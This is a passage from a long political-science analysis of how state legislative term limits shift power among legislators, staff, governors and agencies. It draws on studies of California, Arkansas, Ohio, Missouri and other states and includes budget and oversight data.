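Hijacking does not always mean that one chamber has overpowered the other. Leaders of both chambers also use it to pass agreements they reach late in the session. Environmental leaders used it for a parks bond in 2002 so that fewer members could demand money for their own districts. Only a little over half of the hijacked bills passed. The Assembly could also resist. One Speaker recalled insisting on hearings for 128 rewritten bills that the Senate sent near the end of the 2000 session, and some died when time ran out.

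These records end in 2000, soon after the veterans left. In *Testing the Limit*, Butcher (2020) studied more states over a longer period, partly through 101 interviews with legislators, and concluded that legislatures had largely adapted to term limits. Some of the decline in California's committees may therefore have been a temporary effect of replacing so many members at once.

### What members do when they are about to leave

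A better way to study short horizons is to compare legislators with similar experience, some of whom can run again and some of whom can't. The Arkansas Senate provides something close to an experiment. After each redrawing of districts, all 35 senators draw plastic eggs from a jar to determine whether their next term will last two years or four. Eighteen eggs contain the number 2 and seventeen contain the number 4. At the time, a senator could serve two four-year terms, and two-year terms did not count toward the limit. Senators who drew a 4 therefore reached their limit two years before those who drew a 2.

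Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re-election incentives*, compared the two groups in the sessions of 1997 and 2007, when one group could not run again and the other could run once more. On average, the departing senators introduced slightly more bills (22.9 against 21.5) and passed slightly more (14.6 against 13.4), but cosponsored fewer (36.7 against 40.8). The differences on all five of the study's measures, which also included resolutions and missed votes, could be due to chance.

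The study began with 64 senators and could observe only 49 of them, so it might easily miss a modest effect. Assuming the effect was the same for every senator, Titiunik and Feher could rule out declines larger than about four bills introduced and three bills passed per senator. Four bills is still almost a fifth of the average number introduced. We would also expect little change in Arkansas, because its senators work part-time and those in the study had won their elections with an average of 88 percent of the vote. They were probably under little electoral pressure to begin with, so losing the chance to run again would not remove much.

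Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, had much more data, with about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes from 14 states. They applied a difference-in-differences design to individuals, comparing each legislator's last permitted term with the same person's earlier terms. In simplified form, their model is:

productivity = β × (last permitted term) + legislator's usual level + chamber's level in that session + error

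Here β is the change in a legislator's output in the final term, relative to colleagues who can still run.

Overall output fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Members missed 12.7 percent of votes instead of 10 percent, sponsored about 6 percent fewer bills and scored about 8 percent lower on an index of committee work. The index counts the positions a member holds, so part of that decline may reflect leaders giving committee seats to members who can serve longer. Every estimate of overall output showed a fall, ranging from 0.09 to 0.41 standard deviations depending on the comparison group.

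This does not contradict the result from Arkansas. A 6 percent fall there would have meant a little over one bill per senator, too small a change for Titiunik and Feher to have detected.

The effect was larger in states where members who reach the limit can never return. In an earlier draft, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) also found it largest among members who never sought office again. But many members do run again. Kousser (2005), in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, cites a study of three elections in which 50 to 69 percent of California Assembly members who reached their limit ran for another office. These members still had to please voters, though not always the same ones, so they had less reason to work less hard.

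A short term also doesn't imply a short horizon, since members may hope to stay for many years. *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar* (Titiunik, 2016) used similar lotteries in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas and found that senators with two-year terms missed more votes, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent more money than those with four-year terms. Frequent elections can therefore reduce legislative work even among members with long horizons, because they have to campaign.

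Whether members start to serve different interests matters more for the balance of power than how much work they do. Fouirnaies and Hall found little sign of such a change in members' votes. On interest groups' scales from 0 to 100, members' scores mostly moved by less than one point in their final term. The method would miss changes if some members of a party moved left and others right, but the results don't support the idea that departing members as a group sell out to business or anyone else.

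These studies also don't measure whether members neglect the distant future. The evidence that they do comes mainly from interviews. One Senate committee consultant in California told Cain and Kousser that members no longer pushed legislation "that will show its fruits ten years from now". The researchers expected laws to become small and simple, but found that they had become longer and changed more sections of the legal code. Length is a poor measure of foresight, though, and experienced senators may have added much of it.

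### Stronger Speakers or weaker ones?

Researchers have less evidence on broken relationships. The review of earlier research in *Legislative Term Limits and Ideological Representation* lists weaker ties between the parties among the likely effects of term limits. In Cain and Kousser's interviews, an Assembly committee consultant said that members of different parties no longer had the trust that comes with long experience, but that relations had become more congenial, so nobody wanted to kill anyone else's bills. Broken relationships may therefore have weakened gatekeeping too, even among members who could recognise a bad bill.

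If strangers find it hard to bargain, they may want a leader who can organise them. Shay (2021), in *Do Term Limits "Limit" the Speaker?*, tested this with the written rules of nearly all the states' lower houses from 1981 to 2015. The study used an index of the Speaker's formal powers, such as choosing which committee receives a bill, appointing committee members and controlling their staff. The strictest term limits were associated with an 11 percent increase in these powers, compared with states that had no limits. Shay's explanation, which combines two of the channels, is that members who lack expertise and know each other less well give the Speaker more power so that the chamber can still pass important laws.

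In earlier surveys, by contrast, legislators in states with limits rated their party leaders as less influential. Both findings can be true, because the surveys measured influence and Shay measured formal authority. A Speaker may need more authority to achieve the same result when members know that the Speaker will soon leave. Speakers in states with limits also had much less experience. An early comparison by Governing, a magazine about state and local government, found that they had served in the legislature for an average of 6.4 years, against 18.7 years elsewhere. At the time, limits had not yet removed anyone in Louisiana or Nevada.

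Shay argues that the result casts doubt on the claim that term limits weaken legislatures. It does show that a legislature can respond to lost experience by reorganising itself, which may keep some power from passing to outsiders. But we can't tell from the written rules how often Speakers use their powers or whether they win. Even if power stays in the legislature, it also moves away from ordinary members.

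### When a longer memory becomes power

Someone who knows more than the members has power over them only if the members need that knowledge, cannot get it or check it elsewhere, and want a different outcome from the one that person wants.

How much experience members need depends on the subject. New legislators in California told Cain and Kousser that they could learn procedure fairly quickly, and the Assembly ran a training programme that taught it well. Policy and the budget took much longer. One Assembly member who had worked on local budgets for seven years still found the state budget overwhelming and thought it would take ten years to learn enough to make a difference, but Proposition 140 limited Assembly members to six. Veterans may therefore lose their advantage over new members on floor procedure within a session, but on water policy they can keep it for longer than those members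 are allowed to serve in the Assembly.

Members relied mostly on experienced colleagues for political advice, but they also learned from experienced staff, and they called lobbyists when neither could answer a question. Each of these sources limits the power of the others, provided they don't all depend on the same information. The Assembly also appointed some chairs with relevant careers, such as a chiropractor for the health committee and attorneys for the judiciary committee. But outside expertise has its limits. Under Escutia, one of those attorneys, the judiciary committee stopped far fewer bills than it had under Fenton.

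Differences in aims are the hardest condition to observe. A few new members admitted that lobbyists had drafted or supplied more than 90 percent of their bills in the first year. This gives lobbyists control only over clauses that the members would have removed if they had understood them, and we can't tell from that percentage how many such clauses there were.

These conditions do not apply to power that comes from formal authority. A governor can veto a bill without remembering its history, and a new Speaker can send a bill to a hostile committee on their first day. Memory matters when someone has to persuade or mislead the people who make the decision. An experienced senator who corrects a drafting error in an Assembly bill is using a longer memory to give the bill's author what they wanted. A senator who replaces the text with another bill may be using the same knowledge of procedure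 to pass something the author would have opposed.

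## Legislative staff: more relied on, but in control?

Critics of term limits expected inexperienced members to turn to professional staff, who have often spent decades in the legislature, according to the University of Vermont's *Legislative Term Limits*. Some staff do stay that long, but others come and go as often as the members do, and in some states these shorter-serving staff seem to have gained the most influence.

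### Who can dismiss them

Whether staff can outlast the members depends largely on who has the power to dismiss them.

| Staff | Main work | Who normally decides whether they keep the job | When members leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpartisan analysts and bill drafters | Estimating costs, researching policy and writing bills for any member | The head of their office, who answers to the legislature's leaders | They usually stay |
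| Committee consultants, as California calls its committee policy staff | Analysing the bills sent to one committee | The chair, within limits set by the chamber's leaders | It depends on the new chair |
| Leadership and caucus staff | Strategy and policy for one party | That party's leaders | They often leave with the leader |
| Personal aides | Bills, correspondence and local problems for one member | That member | They need a new employer |

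Staff don't always answer to the person the formal rules put in charge. Colorado's Senate rules give the Secretary of the Senate authority over the parties' caucus staff, but according to the Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan research office, caucus staff in practice report to their own party's leaders.

California's committee consultants have expertise but little job security. Busy members often rely on their written analyses, which summarise a bill's history, the arguments on each side and the groups that support or oppose it. Cain and Kousser describe consultants as generally more professional and less partisan than personal aides. But legislators can dismiss them at will, so a consultant who worked against the chair would be taking a considerable risk.

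The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) surveys legislative staff across the country, and its report *The State of Staff* (2009) put partisan staff at 43 percent of the total. Nearly one in three employees was a personal aide, and almost half of those aides worked in just four states. Nonpartisan staff were older and had been in their jobs longer. Still, a third of the survey's respondents, most of whom were nonpartisan, planned to leave within five years, and nearly half of those planning to leave were going to retire.

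### How California cut its experts

Supporters of Proposition 140 told voters that its cuts to legislative spending would remove "political staffers" and reduce "patronage". Immediately after the measure passed, the legislature had to cut its annual budget by 22 percent, from $214 million to $167.5 million. But legislators mostly spared their own aides and cut nonpartisan experts.

Cain and Kousser traced the staffing of three expert offices: the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises both chambers on the budget, and the research offices of the Senate and the Assembly. Each lost between 33 and 100 percent of its full-time posts. The Assembly Office of Research closed. The Legislative Analyst's Office stayed open, but it no longer analysed the cost of bills before the appropriations committees heard them.

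Total staff fell by only 12.5 percent between 1988 and 1996, partly because many of those who left were the most senior and best paid. The legislature therefore lost a larger share of its expertise than of its staff. The number of committee consultants fell from 173 in 1990 to 143 in 1995 and recovered to 165 by 2000, but the new consultants could not replace the knowledge of the experienced ones who had left.

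Many observers told Cain and Kousser that members were also replacing experienced personal aides with younger, lower-paid people from their campaigns, though the researchers could not obtain data to check this. Some new members regretted hiring only campaign workers, who "didn't even know how to collect the mail". New members were also less likely to have worked as legislative staff themselves. The share who had done so fell from 40 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 1990s.

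These cuts make California a poor test of whether term limits strengthen staff. Term limits increased the demand for advice, because new members knew less, while the budget cuts reduced the supply. If staff didn't gain influence, the cuts may have cancelled out a gain from term limits, and if the remaining analysts did, it may be because there were fewer of them to ask. The cuts also complicate claims about other groups, such as lobbyists, since a new member who asked a lobbyist to explain a bill might have asked the Assembly Office of Research if it had still existed.

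Some critics objected to this combination at the time. The American Prospect's *Constitutional Mischief* (1991) argued that a legislature's independent judgement depends on members who specialise, serve for a long time and can hire technical help. A measure that restricts both tenure and staff therefore undermines two of these three conditions.

The cuts are also some evidence that members were in control. The analysts had long memories and knew the budget better than almost anyone, but they could not protect their own jobs from members who preferred to keep their aides. But most of those members were veterans, and newcomers might have found the analysts harder to do without.

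### Two chambers, two staffing policies

The average tenure of chief consultants to the Assembly's standing committees fell from 8.7 years in 1989 to 4 years in 2000. In the Senate it rose from 5.3 years in 1990 to 7.8 years in 2000. Proposition 140 applied to both chambers, so it cannot by itself explain why tenure fell in one and rose in the other.

Cain and Kousser attribute the difference to how the chambers managed their staff. New Senate chairs received a letter telling them not to remove any committee staff for six months, and then to remove only one consultant. The Senate also matched its most experienced consultants with its more junior chairs, and the Secretary of the Senate's office recruited senior staff to work for new members. One senator, who had kept the existing staff on all three committees she chaired, thought she would probably not have become a chair if she had wanted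 to replace them. Assembly chairs had more freedom. The chair of the public safety committee was not required to keep the staff he inherited, although he did.

Party control may have mattered too. Republicans took over the Assembly in 1995–96 and replaced its long-serving Democratic chairs, while Democrats kept the Senate. A new chair from the other party has reason to choose new consultants, so some of the Assembly's loss might have happened without term limits.

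These figures don't fit the critics' picture of novice members beside staff with decades of service. The Assembly chairs whom Cain and Kousser studied in 1997–2000 had spent an average of about three and a half years in the legislature, so a chief consultant with four years in the job had hardly been there longer. Senate consultants had more experience, but Senate chairs averaged more than thirteen years in the legislature. The gap must have been wider for some pairs, especially since the Senate deliberately gave junior chairs experienced consultants, and some consultants had probably worked elsewhere in the capitol before. But on average, committee staff in neither chamber had much more experience in the legislature than the chairs they worked for.

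### How long staff stay now

Many of California's legislative staff are fairly new. *Assembly Staff Statistics* (2017) found that 54 percent of the 1,193 Assembly employees on a salary list had been there for three years or less, and 29 percent for less than a year. Median tenure was two years and five months. Since members can now spend twelve years in the Assembly, some will outlast several sets of aides. But the figures count only continuous service in the Assembly, so an aide who had just moved from the Senate after ten years would be counted as new. Mekelburg's *Keeping the California Legislative Staff Employed* also describes an apparent retention problem among the legislature's roughly 2,760 staff.

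Experienced staff cost much more than junior ones. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Staff Salaries* (2026), dated August 31, lists one legislative assistant at $6,188 a month, one legislative director at $11,464 and one member's chief of staff at $11,837. A legislature that has to save money quickly therefore has a reason to let its most knowledgeable staff go, as California's did in the 1990s.

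Staff also leave where members face no term limits. New York has none, but Mellins (2025) reported high turnover among state Assembly staff in *Assembly Staff Receive Raises After New York Focus Reporting on Low Pay*. The Assembly had just given them their first significant raise in years, which could strengthen the office that reviews major bills.

In 2021, NCSL counted more than 33,000 staff in the legislatures of the states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. The total has declined since 1996, but a larger share of the jobs are now permanent. Employees hired only for the session fell from 37 percent of staff in 1979 to 15 percent in 2021. Full-time legislatures average 7.9 staff per legislator and part-time ones 1.7, according to State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures*.

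Term limits don't appear to have led legislatures to hire many more permanent staff. NCSL's *Permanent Staff* gives figures for nineteen states, seven of which had term limits in 2009. Between 1996 and 2009, permanent staff grew by 24 percent in those seven states and by 17 percent in the other twelve. But Texas employed almost half of the staff in those twelve states, and staff in the remaining eleven grew by 30 percent.

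North Dakota is hiring more legislative staff before its term limits remove anyone. *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), which the legislature commissioned from the three consultants, projects that the limits will affect 34 percent of sitting legislators in 2028 and 51 percent in 2030. In 2025 lawmakers approved 50 additional staff, 25 in each of two successive two-year budget periods. That is a large increase for a legislature that had only 32 permanent staff in 2009. The hiring will make it hard to tell later whether any gain in staff influence came from members' inexperience or from the larger staff.

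### Which staff gained influence

The national surveys found no clear change in the influence of staff as a whole, but some staff may have gained influence while others lost it. *Assessing Legislative Term Limits in Ohio*, a Bliss Institute study by Green, Marquette and Farmer, surveyed 295 former legislators, staff, administrators, lobbyists and journalists about each kind of staff separately.

| Actor in Ohio | Said its influence had risen | Said it had fallen |
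|---|---|---|
| Partisan staff | 70% | 5% |
| Members' personal staff | 53% | 7% |
| Legislative leaders as a group | 36% | 33% |
| Nonpartisan staff | 20% | 25% |

Slightly more respondents thought nonpartisan staff had lost influence than thought they had gained it, although these staff should have gained the most if influence went to whoever stayed longest. Most respondents disapproved of term limits, which may have made them quick to see harmful effects, but that would not explain why they distinguished so sharply between partisan and nonpartisan staff.

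The Ohio interviews suggest a reason. New members depended on the Speaker, the Senate President and their partisan staffs for policy advice, and turned to their own aides for advice on procedure. A nonpartisan analyst can tell a new member what a bill would cost, but the member also wants to know what the party's leaders think of it, and the leaders' staff can better answer that.

Missouri's staff divided in a similar way. The legislature had employed nonpartisan bill drafters since the 1940s, but partisan staff began to develop only in the late 1990s. After the 2002 election, 90 of the 163 House members were new. For *Missouri Case Study*, Richardson, Valentine and Stokes (2004) interviewed veteran legislators, staff and lobbyists, and concluded that partisan staff had gained the most power. One majority-party staffer described coaching a bill's sponsor before a debate by asking the questions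 opponents would ask. The same staffer told members who had been out of the chamber what they were voting on, and found their dependence "very nerve wracking". A lobbyist complained that partisan staff had become "less experienced and more powerful".

Missouri's nonpartisan staff also received more questions than before, but most were about procedure, and some were about where to find the bathroom. One staff member said of the new members, "I think their policy is coming from somewhere else."

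Other things changed in Missouri besides term limits. The state had redrawn its districts before the 2002 election, and Republicans had just won both chambers for the first time in about half a century. A party that takes power with mostly new members is likely to rely on its own staff anyway. The House also had an unusually strong Speaker, who had helped fund and organise many of the newcomers' campaigns. Staff who speak for such a Speaker may have influence only because members know they are passing on the Speaker's wishes. Shay's finding that Speakers gained formal powers under strict term limits, including control of committee staff, supports this explanation.

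Berman's *The Effects of Legislative Term Limits in Arizona* (2004) drew on more than fifty interviews and found that staff had generally gained influence, though not all equally, while legislative leaders had generally lost power. But Arizona's permanent legislative staff had also nearly doubled, from 323 in 1988 to 631 in 2003, and much of that growth came before term limits first barred anyone in 2000. Staff might therefore have gained influence simply because there were more of them, which is the opposite of the problem in California.

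In a review of the book by Kurtz and colleagues, the political scientist Bernard Grofman noted that term limits had the greatest effect in states whose legislatures were already the most professional. These legislatures tend to have the largest staffs, so having many staff doesn't seem to have protected them from disruption. Term limits may have disrupted them more because they also tended to have more members who had made a career there.

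### Reliance without control

The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* summarises a 2006 Governing article in which the journalist Alan Greenblatt found little evidence that staff had used turnover to impose their own views on inexperienced members, and noted that staff often left as fast as lawmakers did. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an adviser who steered a member successfully would leave little evidence of it.

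A more direct clue is that California's Senate committees stopped fewer bills after term limits, even though their chief consultants had become more experienced. One Senate consultant complained to Cain and Kousser of "less scrutiny of legislation and less quality in both houses". If the consultants had controlled the committees and shared this view, they could have kept stopping weak bills. A single interview can't establish what consultants in general wanted, but at least this one wanted more scrutiny than the committees gave.

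Staff may also know something important but be unable to act on it. In North Dakota, drafters work with each legislator in confidence until the bill is introduced. They may know that two members have asked for almost the same bill when neither member does. Lawmakers regard duplicate bills as a problem, but confidentiality prevents the drafters from telling one member about the other's request. Garty and colleagues list a shift of influence towards staff among the expected effects of term limits. But the research they describe under that heading is about agencies and lobbyists, and they mainly describe staff as becoming repositories of institutional knowledge.

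Bad advice can also change a decision without giving the adviser control. Arizona's House Speaker insisted on large rebates for buyers of alternative-fuel vehicles, and the legislature passed them in 2000. The legislature estimated that they would cost $3 million and the governor estimated $10 million, but the cost rose to more than $500 million. A better estimate might well have stopped the bill. But Berman attributes the mistake to haste and incomplete information, and doesn't suggest that anyone set the figure low to get the bill through. Term limits had not yet removed anyone from Arizona's legislature, so experienced members can also rely too heavily on a poor estimate.

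To show that staff are in control, researchers would need cases where staff and members wanted different things. The California Senate's six-month rule could help, because it kept consultants in place whether or not a new chair wanted them. Suppose a consultant has helped one chair block a certain kind of bill, and the next chair has always voted for such bills. If the committee keeps blocking them until the consultant leaves, the consultant probably has some control. If it starts passing them while the consultant is still there, the consultant is following the chair. Researchers would have to rule out pressure from party leaders, who also chose the chairs.

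Researchers could also compare the written recommendations that nonpartisan analysts often make with how the same members vote in their first and last terms. New members would probably follow the recommendations more often than veterans, but that would show only that new members relied on the advice. It would be evidence of control if members later learned enough to check the advice and then tried to undo decisions they had made because of it.

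## Governors and agencies: the best-supported gain in power

Governors can act against legislators they disagree with, while staff can usually only advise them. Governors usually propose the budget first, so negotiations start from their figures. Most can also veto single items in a spending bill, which US presidents cannot do. Legislatures typically need two-thirds or three-fifths of their members to override a veto, and Butcher notes that New York's once went a hundred years without overriding one. Governors don't need a long memory to use any of these powers. They also direct the agencies, whose officials know how laws work in practice and often stay for decades.

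Governors had all these advantages before term limits, so the advantages alone cannot explain a shift in power. But they help determine who gains if legislators become worse at pushing back. Surveys such as the one by Carey, Niemi and Powell suggest that governors did gain influence, and written budget records offer a way to check this.

### Counting what the legislature changed

California's governor proposes a budget each January, and the legislature passes its own version in the summer. Cain and Kousser compared the two versions using the smallest items in the official documents. For 1980–81, for example, Governor Jerry Brown proposed about $1.78 million for teaching at the Hastings College of Law, and the final figure was about $1.98 million. Cain and Kousser calculated the change as 10.8 percent of the final figure, though the rounded amounts give about 10 percent.

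They added up these changes across higher education, health care and business services, such as the regulation of companies and alcohol sales:

share changed = sum of the changes to each line ÷ total final spending

A legislature can rewrite much of a budget without changing its total. If it moves $10 million from one health programme to another, total health spending stays the same, but two budget lines each change by $10 million. A pilot study for the project looked only at totals for broad programme areas over twenty years and found no clear effect of term limits.

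Cain and Kousser chose areas where officials had real discretion. They left out prisons, for example, because prison spending largely follows the number of prisoners. They took one budget from each of the four sessions in their committee study. They had already paired those sessions by party control, and spending grew at roughly similar rates within each pair.

| Share of the governor's budget that changed | Before limits, under a Democrat (1980–81) | After limits, under a Democrat (2000–01) | Before limits, under a Republican (1987–88) | After limits, under a Republican (1997–98) |
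|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

After term limits, the legislature changed less than half as much of the governor's budget as it had before, whether or not the governor was a Democrat. Cain and Kousser concluded that term limits had greatly weakened the legislature in budget negotiations.

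However, the whole decline came from health care. In the other two areas combined, the share that changed rose slightly, from 7.7 to 8.2 percent under Democratic governors and from 9.2 to 10.0 percent under Republican ones. Health care may be harder for new members to learn, which would fit the idea that lost experience matters most on complicated subjects. But a change specific to health budgets could have produced the same pattern, and a general loss of bargaining power should have affected universities too.

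Growth in health spending also accounts for much of the fall under Democratic governors. Between 1980–81 and 2000–01, the health budget in the study grew from $3.0 billion to $10.2 billion, while the changes to it fell only from $952 million to $887 million (not adjusted for inflation). The evidence from the Republican years is stronger because the dollar amount of the changes fell much further, from $867 million to $271 million.

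Cain and Kousser also checked whether the governor's revisions could explain the fall. The governor revises the January proposal in May, when the state knows more about its tax revenue, so some of the changes they counted may have been the governor's. In the two Republican years, the revisions changed proposed general spending by similar amounts, 2.6 and 2.8 percent. In the Democratic years, they changed it by 0.2 percent in 1980 and 13.7 percent in 2000. The larger revision in 2000 should have made the later legislature look more active, so it doesn't explain the fall.

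### Can so few budgets support the claim?

Four budgets are too few to show much about how the share normally varies from year to year. The two budgets before term limits differ by 5.1 percentage points, compared with falls of 11.1 and 7.6 points afterward. Surprisingly, the legislature changed more of the budget when the governor was a Democrat. Cain and Kousser suggest that faster growth left more money to distribute, or that the two-thirds vote California then required for a budget gave the minority party unusual influence. The share that changes therefore depends on more than whether the legislature can stand up to the governor.

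Evidence from other states makes a fluke less likely. Cain and Kousser report that Kousser's earlier research found similar falls in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, which all had term limits at the time. In Illinois and New Mexico, which had none, legislatures gained power over the budget. All six states, including California, moved in the direction critics of term limits would predict. If each state had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

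That calculation assumes that the states' results were independent, and it does not measure the size of the changes. The six states were also not a random sample. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that four case studies in the Joint Project also found many fewer changes to governors' budgets. But these may not be new evidence, since Cain also worked on that project and some of the cases may be the same.

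Together, these studies make it likely that several legislatures did less to change governors' budgets soon after term limits took effect. They don't establish that the effect was as large elsewhere as in California, or that it lasted.

### Fewer questions and fewer audits

A legislature also needs to find out what agencies do with their money. California's can attach requests for information to the budget, and the Legislative Analyst's Office compiles these requests in an annual report. Cain and Kousser counted an average of 199.2 requests a year from 1985 to 1990. The average fell to 118.8 in the first six reports after voters approved Proposition 140 in November 1990. It was almost the same, 120.7, from 1996 to 2002, when newcomers were replacing the veterans.

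Most of the veterans were still in office when the requests fell, so a loss of memory among members cannot explain the fall. Cain and Kousser think members who expected to leave soon put less effort into unglamorous work. Cuts to expert staff began at the same time and are at least as plausible a cause.

The legislature can also order audits of the agencies. The table's annual averages exclude 1993, when a new Bureau of State Audits took over the work and completed few reports.

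| Average per year | 1980–90 | 1991–96 | 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 45.5 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
| Statewide issues investigated | 40.7 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Departments audited | 33.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 |

Here the newcomers did better than the departing veterans. The number of audits nearly recovered, although the audits covered fewer departments than in the 1980s. Before Proposition 140, auditors finished 58.8 percent of reports before July, in time for the new budget year. From 1996 they finished 44.5 percent by then, but this difference could be due to chance.

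These counts don't measure how useful each audit or request was, and a legislature could ask fewer but better questions. But members and staff told Cain and Kousser that oversight had deteriorated. One Assembly chair blamed members' desire to pass bills and leave a legacy, while a Senate chair said agencies "know that they can wait us out". Hardwick notes that in Michigan, too, fewer legislators came to see overseeing agencies as part of their job.

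### How the legislature investigated Chuck Quackenbush

California's legislature could still hold a powerful official to account. In November 1999, a resident of Woodland Hills called the staff of the Senate Insurance Committee to ask who was paying for public service announcements featuring Chuck Quackenbush, the state's insurance commissioner. Many homeowners in the area were still unhappy with how insurers had handled their claims from the 1994 Northridge earthquake, and Quackenbush had not been especially tough on the insurers.

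Committee staff traced the money to a nonprofit foundation but could not examine the insurance department's records of it. In January 2000, the committee's chair, Jackie Speier, asked Attorney General Bill Lockyer to audit the foundation. The Assembly's insurance committee announced its own investigation in March, and two days later the Los Angeles Times began publishing reports on insurers' payments to Quackenbush's campaign and the foundation.

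The investigation found that department staff had recommended more than $3 billion in fines against insurers. The department had fined only 20th Century, and only $100,000. 20th Century, State Farm and Allstate had given the foundation $11 million, $3 million of which paid for the announcements. Quackenbush testified in June and resigned on July 10, 2000.

Experience helped the investigators. Speier had spent ten years in the Assembly before moving to the Senate, and Tom McClintock had first won an Assembly seat in 1982. Fred Keeley was a newer member but had spent years as a capitol staffer. Less experienced members also did well, including Darrell Steinberg, whose labor committee had stopped fewer bills than Lockyer's two decades earlier. Speaker Robert Hertzberg also gave the Assembly money to hire outside investigators and a lawyer who had worked on white-collar crime at the US Attorney's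 Office.

The legislature could therefore hire expertise that its members lacked, if someone had already told it where to look. We can't tell from a successful investigation how many other problems the legislature missed. This capacity was also hard to keep. Speaker Hertzberg had created an Office of Oversight, but after he reached his term limit in 2002, it "got lost in the shuffle of new Speakers", as one person told Cain and Kousser.

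### What agency heads and statutes suggest

Legislators say that agencies have gained influence, but some agency leaders see it differently. Vakilifathi (2017), in *Term-limited legislators use lawmaking to keep a closer hold on policy implementation*, mentions research in which agency leaders rated legislators under term limits as more influential in making laws than legislators elsewhere. The research appears to be a 2011 study by Susan Miller, Jill Nicholson-Crotty and Sean Nicholson-Crotty.

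The two views may be compatible. Term limits could lead members to spend more effort on passing laws and less on checking how agencies carry them out. Agency leaders would then find legislators more demanding while a bill was under discussion but have more freedom afterward. Each group may also overestimate the other's power because it mainly notices the times when it had to give way.

Vakilifathi argues that legislators who will soon leave write stricter laws to make up for the oversight they won't be there to do. She tested this on state laws about charter schools, which are public schools with more freedom than usual. She collected more than 6,500 sentences on how these schools open, renew their permission to operate, and close, covering 42 states from 1991 to 2013, and used a computer program to separate wording that requires an action from wording that permits it. After a state adopted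 term limits, its legislature added 21 percent more mandatory words. The number also rose with the share of members in their final term.

This is the most direct evidence that short horizons can reduce officials' freedom. A rule can bind an official long after the member who wrote it has left, and later members can enforce it without remembering the debate. But someone still has to notice when an official ignores the rule, and formal oversight seems to have declined.

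The study also covers only one subject. Many of the officials it concerns sit on local school boards, so tighter rules for them don't necessarily weaken the governor's own agencies. More mandatory words may also just mean longer laws, which Cain and Kousser found in California after term limits. Agencies may even have written some of the rules themselves. Hardwick cites research by Kroeger, which found that a larger share of bills begin as agency requests in states that have term limits or whose legislatures have fewer resources.

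Hardwick's own survey complicates the idea that new members depend on agencies. In fall 2016, she contacted 793 agency heads and received 110 complete responses. She asked the agency heads about their general contact with legislators, how often legislators approached them for information about their programmes or policies, and how often they approached legislators. She scored the answers from 0 (never) to 3 (at least weekly).

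| Average frequency | States without term limits | States with term limits |
|---|---|---|
| General contact | 2.06 | 1.73 |
| Legislators seeking information from agency heads | 1.60 | 1.16 |
| Agency heads seeking information from legislators | 1.31 | 0.78 |

After accounting for differences between agencies and states, Hardwick found no clear difference in general contact between states with and without term limits, but her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one. The difference in requests for information remained, whichever side made the request. She estimated that the odds of an agency head reporting more frequent requests were about a third as large in states with term limits.

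She had expected agency heads to ask legislators for less information, since newcomers know less, and legislators to ask agency heads for more. Legislators instead asked for less. New members might be asking lower-ranking officials, whom the survey did not cover, getting their information elsewhere, or asking fewer questions altogether. Asking fewer questions would fit the decline in information requests in California and could give agencies more freedom, even though members relied on them less.

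But only 31 agency heads in states with term limits answered the question about legislators' requests. The survey was also conducted only once, so it can't show whether requests fell after term limits or had always been rarer in those states.

### What seventeen states looked like later

Butcher examined budgets from 2008 to 2018 in twelve states with term limits and five without. Most of the limits had been in effect for years by then. She compared the total the governor proposed with the total the legislature approved. She counted a budget as a success for the governor if the two were almost equal, for the legislature if it approved less, and for both if it approved more.

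Budgets and vetoes did not differ distinctly between states with and without term limits. Butcher did see governors in states with term limits do slightly better than she expected from each state's formal rules. Those rules, such as whether the legislature shares the power to propose a budget, seemed to matter more than term limits.

Adding up her results shows how uncertain even the slight advantage is.

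| Outcome, 2008–2018 | States with term limits (130 budgets) | States without (35 budgets) |
|---|---|---|
| Success for the governor | 21% | 26% |
| Success for both | 50% | 49% |
| Success for the legislature | 29% | 26% |

In these raw totals, governors did slightly worse in states with term limits. But the comparison depends heavily on two states. Ohio's legislature cut the governor's total in all eleven years, and New Jersey, which has no term limits, produced seven of the nine successes for governors in states without them. Excluding those two states, governors succeeded with 23 percent of budgets under term limits and 8 percent elsewhere. Five comparison states are too few to settle the question.

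Butcher's measure also misses the kind of change that Cain and Kousser counted. If a legislature rewrites hundreds of lines but keeps the total the same, she counts it as the governor's success. Cain and Kousser's pilot study of broad totals also found no clear effect, so Butcher's result doesn't contradict their finding. Butcher also has no data from before term limits, so she can't show whether each legislature became weaker.

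Some of Butcher's examples show legislatures resisting. Colorado records how its legislature responds to the governor's requests and what the governor asks for next. In the nine such exchanges she lists from 2010 and 2012, the legislature approved nothing three times, only part of the request three times, and more than the governor had asked for three times. Colorado was one of the states where Kousser had found a decline in changes to the budget, so its legislature may have since regained power, or it may have kept considerable power despite the decline.

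Butcher also interviewed legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma. More than 60 percent of those who answered spent little or no time monitoring agencies, and the time they spent didn't vary with their experience. She suggests that most legislators have never had much reason to do this work, because it wins few votes.

About three-quarters of legislators relied on agency workers at least to some extent when forming opinions, and newer members relied on them more. In Butcher's model, each additional year of service lowered the odds of greater reliance by about 5 percent, which would be about a third over eight years. New members can therefore rely on agencies more than their experienced colleagues, even if legislators in states with term limits contact agency heads less often than legislators elsewhere.

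### Memory, impatience and formal powers

The evidence that memory matters is better for agencies than for governors. Newer members rely more on agency workers, and an official who expects to stay can delay until a troublesome chair leaves. One Missouri legislator told Butcher that agencies "stone wall" and wait members out. But this advantage depends partly on how long officials expect to stay, since an official with no special knowledge could also outlast a member.

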